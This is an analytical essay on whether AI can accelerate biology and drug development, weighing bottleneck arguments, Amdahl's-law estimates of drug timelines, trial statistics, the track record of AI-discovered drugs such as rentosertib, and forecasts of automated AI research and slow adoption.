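Economists call the extra output from one more unit of an input its marginal return. An air force that is short of planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei applies the idea to intelligence, and asks which other inputs run short once intelligence is plentiful. His list is:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
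- **Data.** Biologists have plenty of measurements, but few of them isolate one effect from the thousands of other things going on in a cell.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even enormous computing power lets people predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** These include the laws on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- **Physical laws.** Nobody can get round these.

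He expects the other limits to loosen over time, because clever people find ways round them. Researchers might develop a cell culture to use in experiments that now need live animals, or a government might agree to run trials with less paperwork.

His factor of ten applies to the few major discoveries, about one a year, that he credits with most of biology's progress. He thinks a shortage of talent holds them back. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, and often make several, which suggests skill matters more than luck. Many of the projects were small and unfashionable, so money was probably not the constraint. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large AI workforce could pursue many at once. Some also came decades late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

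The CRISPR example only partly supports the claim that more or better thinkers would speed up discovery. Biologists saw the repeated DNA sequences in the 1980s but didn't know what they did. In 2005 several groups searched databases and noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched viruses. More or better thinkers might have spotted that sooner, once the databases held enough viral DNA. But researchers then needed experiments on living bacteria to confirm that CRISPR was an immune system, and more experiments to make it cut DNA where they wanted. The fact that some scientists make several big discoveries is also ambiguous evidence, since one big discovery brings a scientist better funding and students for the next.

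Niko McCarty, a biology writer, thinks laboratory work would slow AI down long before any trial began. He points out in *Levers for Biological Progress* that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells can take a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. Without trying it, nobody can reliably predict whether a bacterium will make a working protein from a given plant gene. He quotes a biologist whose laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining one of its experiments. McCarty does think researchers can speed experiments up, for example by replacing the usual laboratory bacterium, which doubles every 20 minutes, with one that doubles every 9.4 minutes.

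Others think Amodei is too cautious. One participant in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, asked how anyone could be confident that AI would not find a way round most of these bottlenecks. The question is reasonable, but it doesn't provide a numerical estimate that forecasters could use.

### Amdahl's law and a 12.5-year drug

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out that adding processors to a computer speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. His argument gives a formula for any process with a bottleneck:

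total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the steps that get faster, and *s* is how many times faster they get. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, takes as long as before. If *p* is one half, the whole job can go at most twice as fast, even if *s* is infinite.

Human testing is the longest stage of drug development. Brown, Wobst and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical development times for innovative drugs*, analysed 405 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2010 and 2020 and found a median of 8.3 years from the first human trial to approval. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) gives 12 to 15 years for the full process from research to approval. IQVIA, a health-data company, found that the average time from patent filing to launch ranged from under 11 years to more than 17, depending on the year.

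If a drug takes 12.5 years to develop and 8.3 of them go to human trials and review, the earlier work takes 4.2 years, so *p* is 4.2/12.5, or about 0.34. If AI made all the earlier work ten times faster, that work would take five months and development would take 8.7 years. This would save just under four years, a speed-up of about 1.4. Even if the earlier work took no time, the speed-up would be only 1.5.

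Other estimates of how long each stage takes give similar overall speed-ups. The think tank ITIF, in *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* (2024), estimates five to six years for the early work and 9.1 for trials, which gives a speed-up of about 1.5. If the total is 15 years, with 8.3 in trials and review, the speed-up is 1.7. Novartis also forecasts a speed-up of 1.5 in development time, which would save about as much time as eliminating nearly all the work before human trials.

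The result depends far more on the trials. If they took one year, as Amodei thinks realistic for very effective drugs, and the earlier work went ten times faster, a drug would take 1.4 years, an almost ninefold speed-up. OpenAI's report also calls trials "the real bottleneck", and cites an estimate that AI tools could cut the clinical phase by more than 20%. A 20% cut would save a useful 1.7 years, but trials would still take far longer than one year.

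### More drugs, or the same drugs sooner

Used this way, Amdahl's law describes the development of one drug but leaves out *throughput*, the number of drugs that complete development each year.

Suppose companies put 100 drug candidates into human trials every year and 10 eventually win approval. If AI improved the choice of candidates so that 30 won approval, the number of new drugs would triple even if trials took just as long. But according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026), sceptics think the failure rate could stay around 90%, because better-engineered molecules don't remove the uncertainty about how people will respond to them.

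Higher throughput would take years to reach patients. If the better drug candidates entered trials in 2027, most of the extra approvals would come around 2035. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper that forecasts very fast progress, accepts that there could be such lags but argues that a fixed lag of a few years would delay a century's worth of progress in a decade but would not prevent it.

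That is correct if the lag is fixed and happens only once. But suppose a cure for Alzheimer's takes three attempts, each building on what researchers learned from testing the last one in patients. Phases I and II take 5.9 years on average, so three attempts would take nearly 18 years, and a million AI scientists working in parallel wouldn't change that. If each attempt took a year, the three would take three years. Amodei expects "a few tries" to be enough, and he is much more confident about work that can be done in parallel than about work that must be done in sequence. That is why he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but not to the idea of a century of progress in one year.

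The claims in the dispute therefore need sorting by what they promise:

| Claim | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| AI raises the rate of major biological discoveries tenfold (Amodei) | Throughput |
| A century of biology in 5 to 10 years (Amodei) | Throughput, and waiting time wherever one discovery depends on another |
| About a year from start to finish for a very effective drug (Amodei) | Waiting time |
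| Cancer and Alzheimer's become "relics of the past" in under a decade (Amodei) | Both |
| Development falls from twelve years to eight (Novartis) | Waiting time |
| Success in trials rises from 8% to 12% (Novartis) | Throughput |

Estimates of cost savings are usually evidence about throughput. Szalay, writing for the OECD, calculates that cutting the failure rate at every step of drug discovery by a fifth, for example from 30% to 24%, would halve the cost of a project. This holds for a chain of about eight steps, because the chance of success would rise by a factor of (0.76/0.70)⁸, or about 1.9. Companies could then afford to develop nearly twice as many drugs, but none would arrive sooner.

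Putting more drugs through trials could even lengthen the wait for new treatments. At the average success rates, about 15 of every 100 candidates reach Phase III, the largest and most expensive stage. If AI tripled approvals by raising success in Phase II, about 45 would reach it. Bain's *How to Break Through Pharma's Innovation Bottleneck with AI* says that more than half of trial sites already say they are short of capacity, and that trial timelines have grown by more than a third in a decade. Amodei said in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would discover drugs so quickly that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up".

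### Teslo's case against one-year trials

That interview prompted a reply from Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which campaigns for faster trials. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), she attributes to Amodei the view that better drugs would cut trials to a year. The transcript of Patel's interview, *We are near the end of the exponential*, doesn't quite support this. Amodei says that trials will go much faster "but not infinitely fast", and Patel then supposes that they take a year. But Amodei's essay does give a figure of about a year, so her criticism still applies to his view.

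Her main point is that better drug design raises a trial's chance of success, but the trial's speed depends on how long it takes to recruit patients, satisfy regulators, ship vials to hospitals and then see whether the drug has worked. A company that was certain of its drug would still need to do all this.

Teslo also distinguishes small early trials, which show researchers how a drug behaves in the body, from Phase III trials, which mainly check whether it works well enough to approve. Optimists sometimes suggest that AI will get so good at choosing drugs that Phase III becomes a formality. Teslo answers that AI models learn mostly from cells and animals, which are poor guides to people. To choose drugs that well, the models would need much more data from early human trials, which would still run at their present speed.

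Teslo's test case is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, because it already has something close to the accurate prediction of which drugs will work that optimists hope AI will provide. Rats lose bone after researchers remove their ovaries, much as women do after menopause, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in women. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in Phase III 83.7% of the time, compared with 57.8% for drugs across all diseases. Yet Teslo counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development.

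Teslo blames the cost of the trials. Fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, so a company has to enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, which costs $500 million to $1 billion. Long trials also use up the years in which a patent protects the drug. She cites a 2015 analysis of cancer research which estimated that getting a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment in it by 7% to 23%. If so, long trials reduce the number of treatments developed, because companies avoid diseases whose treatments take a long time to test.

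This is good evidence that accurate prediction isn't enough by itself, but weaker evidence that trial costs are the whole explanation. Osteoporosis already has cheap drugs that work fairly well, yet fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture receive any treatment, according to *Proxy Praxis*, a case study by the Washington think tank IFP. A company might reasonably doubt that a better drug would sell. Rat studies also can't reveal every harm. Merck tested its drug odanacatib for 12 years in more than 16,000 women and found that it worked, then abandoned it because it raised the risk of stroke.

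### What could make trials shorter

One reader who replied to Teslo on the website of her publisher, Asimov Press, objected that Amodei doesn't mean today's drug-design tools. The reader argued that an AI as capable as the best researchers could invent faster ways of testing drugs, such as accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. The reader also thought that nobody would need 15 years of studies if every patient were healthy a few months after taking a new drug.

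The mathematics of trials supports part of that reply. For two equal groups, a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and the usual threshold for statistical significance, a trial has to record about

42 / (ln *k*)² fractures

where *k* is the fracture rate on the drug divided by the rate without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 3% of untreated patients break a bone each year and the trial lasts three years:

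| Reduction in fractures | Fractures the trial must record | People it must enrol |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (*k* = 0.8) | 844 | about 10,400 |
| 50% (*k* = 0.5) | 88 | about 1,300 |
| 90% (*k* = 0.1) | 8 | about 160 |

A trial of a drug that prevented nearly all fractures would need to be only about one-sixtieth the size of a trial of a drug slightly better than existing ones. About 500 people followed for one year would be enough.

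But a trial of 160 people would reveal little about safety. If none of the 80 patients on the drug had a stroke, the true risk could still be nearly 4%, because when something never happens among *n* patients, its rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Harms like odanacatib's show up only in large trials, or after thousands of people have started taking the drug. Regulators could approve a very effective drug early and keep monitoring patients, but then the patients would bear more of the risk.

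Some evidence suggests that better-targeted drugs move faster. *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* found that cancer drugs developed for patients with a particular biological marker spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, compared with 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. This counts against Teslo's view that a trial's speed has little to do with the quality of the drug, although the two groups probably differed in other ways too.

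Smaller trials aren't always quicker, however. Brown and colleagues estimated that drugs with rare-disease status took 1.5 years longer than others, perhaps because eligible patients are hard to find. The two fastest drugs in their data took 984 and 1,043 days. One of them, a cystic fibrosis treatment, came from Vertex, the sceptic Jeff Leiden's company. Even with trials that short, a drug that normally takes 12.5 years would take a little over three if its early work went ten times faster, about a fourfold speed-up. The fastest COVID-19 vaccines took eight months, compared with a median of 7.3 years in *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases*, but they benefited from emergency conditions.

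A higher success rate could shorten trials by making companies more willing to overlap phases. Starting Phase III halfway through Phase II would save about 1.8 years. Companies seldom do this because Phase II fails 71% of the time, and they would then lose whatever they had already spent on Phase III. If AI raised the Phase II success rate to 80%, they would lose that money only one time in five, and many more companies would probably take the risk.

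Surrogate endpoints save time too. In Brown and colleagues' analysis, the FDA's accelerated approval, which often relies on them, was associated with a development time about three years shorter. On 19 December 2025 the FDA accepted the change in hip bone density over 24 months as a substitute for counting fractures in osteoporosis trials. IFP estimates that such trials enrol 500 to 1,000 patients and cost under $100 million.

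Getting that agreement took 12 years, even though doctors had measured bone density since the 1980s and companies had already collected all the necessary data. A small group of academics spent about five years finding results from 50 trials and negotiating access to them, on a total budget of roughly $2 million. They then spent seven years in the FDA's qualification process. AI could have done the analysis quickly, but that would have saved little of the 12 years.

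Regulators also have reason to be cautious. In an earlier trial, fluoride raised bone density but did not reduce fractures, because it also made bone more brittle. Similar mistakes are more likely with new markers, which have not been tested in decades of trials.

Changing the rules could speed up the start of testing. In Australia, most early trials can begin once an ethics committee has approved them and the company has notified the regulator. In the United States, companies normally also need clearance from the FDA. Teslo says Australian sites can start giving patients drugs about twice as fast, based on informal interviews with industry leaders. A faster start would save months from a process that takes eight years or more, but would matter more to researchers who need many small trials in quick succession.

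### Why AI research might escape the bottleneck

AI researchers run most of their experiments on computers. An AI agent can change a training program, run it, read the result and try again without growing cells or recruiting patients. Some researchers therefore expect AI to speed up its own development much more than it speeds up medicine.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues set out the argument that as AI improves, it does more of the research, so the effective workforce grows and builds still better AI. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies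 now employ.

Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with *r*, roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Once AI research is fully automated, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the research workforce, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

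If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of four months, progress would be ten times as fast after ten doublings, or about 18 months. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last and the feedback loop weakens. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast in about a year and a half. A year of progress at today's speed would then take five weeks.

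The estimates of *r* rest on limited historical data, and the assumption that nothing else would get in the way is a large one. The most obvious obstacle is computing power, which researchers need for experiments as well as for running AI workers. If research needs computing power and researchers in fixed proportions, as an airline needs planes and pilots, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

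Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace computing power. In their main model it does so easily, so AI could keep speeding up its own development. Their other model assumes that experiments have to grow as the leading AI systems grow, and in that model extra labour is almost useless without extra chips. They had little data on spending and wages. The answer depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in the largest models. Chan and colleagues think researchers can already use small experiments this way to some extent and could get better at it, but they say nobody has enough data to settle the question.

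Training time is another obstacle, because a leading model can take three months or more to train, which makes it hard to achieve a year of progress every five weeks. Companies would have to get most of their gains by improving models they had already trained, or find ways to train new ones much faster. They have done some of both, but nobody knows how much progress either can produce.

The remaining human work also limits how much cheaper AI can speed up research. In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), cheaper AI increases the amount of research each chip can do, while more capable AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. In Amdahl's law, efficiency raises *s*, the speedup on automated tasks, and capability raises *p*, the share of work that is automated. If people still had to do tasks that used to take up 10% of the time, research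 could never go more than ten times as fast, however cheap AI became. The model deliberately leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether those would first stop AI from speeding up its own development.

In AI research, *p* seems to be rising quickly. Chan and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's figures, the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Forecasters converted METR's estimate for October into a 1.7x speed-up from AI. By Amdahl's law, that speed-up is impossible if more than 59% of the original research time is in steps that AI can't shorten. A smaller bottleneck could still keep the speed-up well below tenfold.

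Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks other limits will make the effect smaller than many people imagine. Even if that feedback loop were very strong, it would make little difference to a single drug unless it also changed how trials work. Making the early work 1,000 times faster instead of 10 times faster would bring the 12.5-year drug to patients only five months sooner.

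## What clinical trials of AI-discovered drugs have shown

If AI can predict which drugs will work in people, AI-discovered drugs should fail less often in Phase II. By March 2026, more than a hundred drugs that AI had helped discover had entered human trials. They pass Phase I more often than other drugs. Few have finished Phase II, and estimates of their success rate there range from under 20% to 45%.

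### What counts as AI-discovered

Regulators don't define the term, and the FDA doesn't record whether a company used AI to find a drug. Everybody who counts these drugs therefore has to choose a definition. Companies apply the label to very different contributions:

- **AI chose the target and designed the molecule.** Insilico Medicine, a biotech company listed in Hong Kong, credits AI with both steps for rentosertib, its lung drug.
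- **AI designed a molecule for a target that biologists already knew.** Generate:Biomedicines engineered its asthma antibody GB-0895 this way.
- **AI screened molecules that chemists had made by other means.** Chinese researchers did this for mprosevir, a COVID-19 pill.
- **AI matched a molecule to a disease.** This includes finding new uses for old drugs.

The number of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials depends on which drugs qualify as AI-discovered. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a conference paper that found 117 at 63 companies, and an industry tracker that counted more than 173 in early 2026. The two counts are only months apart, so most of the difference probably comes from the definitions.

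A trial success also means different things depending on whether AI chose the target or designed the molecule. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that success in Phase I depends mostly on the molecule, while success in Phase II depends on the target. Only a drug with an AI-chosen target therefore tests whether AI can work out what drives a disease. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that the largest group of AI programmes at small companies used AI to design the molecule, typically for a known target.

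### The pooled success rates

The most quoted figures come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues at Boston Consulting Group, which covered 75 drugs from companies built around AI. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, 21 of the 24 drugs with Phase I results succeeded, as did four of the ten with Phase II results.

A larger analysis, published in *Cancer Treatment Reviews* in 2026, covers the 129 AI-enabled drugs that companies had begun testing in people by 1 March. It found success rates of 77.8% in Phase I and 19.5% in Phase II, and only five of the drugs had reached Phase III, according to Live Trading News' *AI is finding drugs faster*. The consultancy Oliver Wyman reported a more encouraging Phase II result, with 45% of AI programmes advancing, compared with 29% across the industry. PYMNTS notes that this finding comes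 from limited clinical data.

IQVIA made the fairest comparison, because it compared AI programmes at small biotech companies with other programmes at companies of similar size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI programmes succeeded in Phase I, a much higher rate than the other programmes achieved, but the AI programmes did no better than the others in Phase II. Roland warns that the group was small.

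The last column below is the product of the success rates at each stage, assuming that AI-discovered drugs succeed as often as other drugs in Phase III (58%) and regulatory review (91%).

| Drugs | Phase I | Phase II | Approvals per 100 drugs entering trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| All drugs, 2011–2020 | 52% | 29% | 8 |
| AI-discovered, 2024 analysis | 87% | 40% | 18 |
| AI-enabled, *Cancer Treatment Reviews* | 77.8% | 19.5% | 8 |
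| AI-enabled at small companies, IQVIA | 75% | 29% (assuming the industry average) | 11 |

Optimists tend to use the 18% estimate for overall success. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook projects the same rise, from about 8% to 18%, but notes that only ten trials had finished. With the rates from *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, the higher success rate in Phase I and the lower one in Phase II cancel out. IQVIA's figures imply an overall rate of about 11%, close to the 12% that Novartis thinks AI might achieve.

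### How little ten drugs can settle

A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For four successes in ten, the lower limit is the rate *p* at which four or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

Σ (from *k* = 4 to 10) C(10, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(10−*k*) = 0.025

Here C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* drugs out of ten. Solving this gives a lower limit of 12%. The upper limit is 74%, the rate at which four or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time. So the true Phase II success rate could be less than half the industry's 29% or two and a half times as high. If AI made no difference, there would still be about a one-in-three chance that at least four of the ten drugs would succeed.

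Estimates of the historical average success rate in Phase II also differ. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts it at about 40%, which would mean that AI brought no improvement. The data firm Citeline puts it at 28%, according to A&O Shearman's *AI In Life Sciences* (2026), and compared with that, the 40% rate for AI-discovered drugs would be a large gain.

It would take about 140 finished Phase II programmes to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true success rate of 40% from one of 29%. If the true rate were 58%, twice as high as 29%, about 20 would be enough.

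Oliver Wyman's 45% comes from 46 programmes, roughly half of them still running. If the rate covers only the finished ones, it represents about ten successes out of 23, with a confidence interval of roughly a quarter to two-thirds. In the conference paper, only eight of the 117 drugs had completed Phase II. With so many trials unfinished, dividing successes by all the drugs that have entered Phase II gives a much lower rate than dividing by those that have finished it, which may explain part of the gap between 19.5% and 45%.

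The Phase I result is firmer. The interval for 21 successes in 24 runs from 68% to 97%, which excludes the industry's 52%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But AI may not deserve all the credit:

- Most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely, according to Bender and colleagues, whose argument *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises.
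- The 2024 analysis included old drugs with new uses, and doctors often have years of safety data on those.
- Much of the outcome data came from the companies themselves, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* points out.

The trial evidence fits the view that AI has become good at designing molecules that behave well in the body, but it doesn't yet show that AI is better at choosing what those molecules should do.

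### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the most advanced drug for which researchers used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and kills half of patients within three to four years. Existing drugs slow the damage but don't reverse it.

Insilico's target-finding software ranked a protein called TNIK first among possible targets for treating fibrosis. Cancer researchers already knew TNIK well, but nobody had treated fibrosis by blocking it. Insilico used generative AI to design a molecule that blocks TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing a drug candidate. Insilico says traditional methods take two and a half to four years. The company then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

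In June 2023 the company began enrolling patients in a Phase IIa trial, a small early version of Phase II, at 22 Chinese sites. Doctors gave 17 patients a placebo and split 54 others equally between three doses. They were mainly testing safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. According to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*, after 12 weeks:

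- Patients on the top dose, 60 mg once a day, had gained 98.4 ml on average (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9).
- Patients on placebo had lost 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6).

The difference is about 119 ml, with an interval of roughly −10 to 250 ml when calculated from the two ranges, so the trial narrowly fails to rule out no benefit. The top dose also had the best result of the three, and picking the best of several small groups tends to exaggerate an effect. Seven of the 18 patients on the top dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Chance could easily produce that gap, but the gap is still a reason to watch safety in a larger trial. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

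Promising early results do not always last. Recursion, another AI drug company, tested its drug REC-994 in patients with a disorder of blood vessels in the brain. Lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% on placebo. The company dropped the drug in May 2025 after longer-term results looked no different from the natural course of the disease.

Rentosertib's Phase III trial should settle much of this. Insilico Medicine (2026) gave the first patient a dose on 9 September. It plans to enrol 320 people at 47 Chinese centres, treat them for 52 weeks and compare how fast their lung capacity declines. The trial registry estimates that the main data collection will end on 30 October 2029. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects that, if all goes well, the drug will be approved three to four years after the trial's start.

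AI has affected little of rentosertib's total development time. The early work and first safety tests took about 30 months and were over by mid-2023, so the project must have begun by the end of 2020. The last Phase IIa patient finished in August 2024, according to Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF*. The first Phase III dose came 25 months later, a longer gap than the company took to find the target and design the drug. If approval comes in 2030, rentosertib will have taken at least nine years. That would be shorter than Novartis's twelve-year average, but about what a company would expect after saving a couple of years at the start.

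### Drugs that regulators have judged or soon will

The FDA (2026) approved lirafugratinib on 23 September for previously treated patients whose bile duct cancer has a particular genetic change. Relay Therapeutics discovered the drug with a platform that combines computer modelling, including machine learning, with laboratory experiments. Earlier drugs already blocked the drug's target, the protein FGFR2, along with related proteins. News reports in November could therefore still say that the FDA had cleared no AI-designed drug, though Relay could fairly call lirafugratinib the first approved medicine from its platform.

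OncLive's *FDA Approves Lirafugratinib for Pretreated, Locally Advanced or Metastatic Cholangiocarcinoma* (2026) describes the trial behind the approval, in which every patient took the drug and knew it. Tumours shrank substantially in 46% of 116 patients, and the responses lasted a median of 11.8 months, according to Elevar Therapeutics (2026), which sells the drug. These are good results for a disease with few treatments, but without a comparison group nobody can say how much longer patients live. The trial started in 2020, so human testing and review took about six years. The median clinical development time for cancer drugs aimed at a biological marker is just under five years, so this approval is no evidence that AI shortened the clinical stage.

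Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese drugmaker Takeda, beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial in June 2026 and is due for an FDA decision in the first quarter of 2027. Whether it counts as AI-discovered is in doubt. According to IntuitionLabs, Nimbus and Schrödinger started designing it around 2016 using physics-based simulations of how tightly molecules bind, and other researchers had already validated its target. Approval in early 2027 would come about eleven years after design began.

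Chinese regulators have given mprosevir conditional approval for mild to moderate COVID-19. This account comes from an announcement by Westlake University, which helped develop the drug, as reported by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The team searched a library of 49 billion compounds, each labelled with a DNA tag, and found more than 100 promising candidates. An AI model narrowed these to nine within days, and six of the nine performed well in laboratory tests. AI also helped the team refine the chosen molecule over the next two years.

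The team took three and a half years from finding the candidate to finishing the trials, which is extremely fast for a drug. But COVID-19 trials are short, since patients recover or worsen within weeks. Pfizer first made the active ingredient of its COVID-19 pill, Paxlovid, in July 2020 and had emergency authorisation in the United States by December 2021, helped by the chemistry it had done on an earlier coronavirus. Mprosevir's development was probably fast more because of the disease than because of the AI model, which mostly saved the team from testing about 90 molecules by hand.

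### The sceptics' evidence

Several AI-discovered drugs have failed for the usual reasons. DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder often called the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, needed less than 12 months of early research, compared with an industry average of about four and a half years. Its developers dropped it in 2022, two years after testing began. BenevolentAI's eczema cream was safe in a trial of 91 adults but didn't reduce itching or inflammation. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of such setbacks, also describes how Exscientia, which had designed DSP-1181, stopped a cancer programme after a competitor's data suggested that the approach didn't work well. These failures are consistent with the pooled figures, but because most drugs fail, a list of failures can't show whether AI-discovered drugs fail more or less often than others.

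The same problem affects Jeff Leiden's account that Vertex tried some 50 AI companies without getting a working drug. Its significance depends on what he meant by "working". If he meant an approved drug, the result is unsurprising. Researchers at Eli Lilly estimated in 2010 that about 4% of projects that start searching for a molecule end in an approved drug. At that rate, 50 ordinary projects would have about a 13% chance of producing no approved drug, even with unlimited time. Most AI partnerships are also too recent for any drug to have completed its trials.

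If Leiden meant a candidate good enough to test in people, the result is much worse for the AI companies. By the Lilly estimates, about a third of ordinary projects get that far, so 50 failures in a row would be almost impossible by chance. But Leiden was recounting his company's experience in conversation, and Vertex may have given outsiders the problems that its own chemists found hardest. His account is a good reason to doubt AI companies' sales pitches, but it isn't enough to calculate a success rate.

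According to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026), an August 2026 assessment in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* found that clinically meaningful improvements from AI were still lacking. It also found that much of the field had become good at modelling data without proving that the models lead to better decisions about drugs. This leaves open whether later evidence will show a benefit.

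Insilico's co-chief executive, Ren Feng, agrees, despite his large commercial interest in claiming the opposite. He told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate, mainly because too few have finished late-stage trials. At the same event, the Nobel-winning chemist Michael Levitt said that scientists have good computer models of proteins but not of patients, though he wouldn't be surprised if Phase III results were predictable in five years.

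Funding is a poorer guide to progress than trial results. Hassabis's drug company, Isomorphic Labs, set a biotech record with its $5 billion funding round in November 2026, according to BioSpace. It has now raised at least $7.7 billion but has no drug in human trials and has not announced which drugs it is developing. Hassabis first expected trials to start by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. The delay is awkward for optimists because it has come before human testing, in the part of drug development that AI is supposed to shorten most.

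### What has reached patients, and what is due by 2029

No drug with both an AI-chosen target and an AI-designed molecule has yet reached patients outside a trial. By its developer's own comparison, rentosertib is perhaps one to two and a half years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Of the approved drugs, lirafugratinib spent about as long in human testing as similar drugs, while AI probably shortened mprosevir's development by months. Roland reports that development across the industry took longer in 2025, matching the slowest point of the past decade. Both the trials and the gaps between them lasted longer.

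Results due by about 2029 could change the evidence on AI-discovered drugs, to different degrees. Zasocitinib's approval would change it least, since the Phase III results are already in and the drug's discovery relied more on physics-based methods than on machine learning. Generate:Biomedicines began Phase III trials of GB-0895 in December 2025, with about 1,600 patients planned. If they finish on schedule, they will show whether an AI-engineered antibody can compete in a disease where the target is already familiar.

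Rentosertib's result will be better evidence of how well AI understands disease, but it is still only one drug. Suppose an optimist thinks AI-discovered drugs pass Phase III 80% of the time, while a sceptic expects the usual 58%. Someone who thought the two views equally likely should put the probability that the optimist is right at 58% if rentosertib succeeds and 32% if it fails.

The pooled Phase II rate would be better evidence. If about 78% of the 129 drugs in the *Cancer Treatment Reviews* count get through Phase I, about 100 will enter Phase II. Perhaps half of those could finish Phase II by 2029, enough to detect a doubling of the success rate but probably not a rise from 29% to 40%.

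Researchers discovered all of these drugs with older AI. Insilico designed rentosertib before 2023, with far weaker tools than are available now. If a company starts work with the best AI of December 2026, takes 18 months to find a candidate and then runs Phases I and II at average speed, it will get its Phase II result in 2034.

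## What studies of AI in everyday use show

Drug trials take years, but programmers, scientists and doctors already use AI at work, so researchers can measure how much it helps now. These studies test the sceptics' main argument about adoption, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025).

### The argument that adoption is slow

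In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor say they think AI could matter as much as electricity. They call it "normal" because they expect it to change the economy the way electricity did, over decades and under human control. They distinguish *invention* (new methods, such as large language models), *innovation* (products that use them) and *diffusion* (the spread of those products as people and organisations change how they work). A model can improve much faster than a hospital or a law firm can adapt.

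Narayanan's favourite example is the factory. Early factories had one large steam engine, which drove the machines through shafts and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with an electric generator, which didn't work well. Over the next 40 years they learned that they could send electricity wherever they needed it and so rearrange the building around an assembly line. They also had to change how they trained and hired workers. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan predicted that reorganising work around AI would take a couple of decades. He thought it had not really started even in software.

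He and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors are dangerous. Epic, which makes the patient-record software in many American hospitals, supplied hundreds of them with a system to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own patients and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. A careful hospital would now test such a tool on its own patients first, which takes time. But hundreds of hospitals had not waited, so the case is better evidence that medicine should adopt AI slowly than that it always does.

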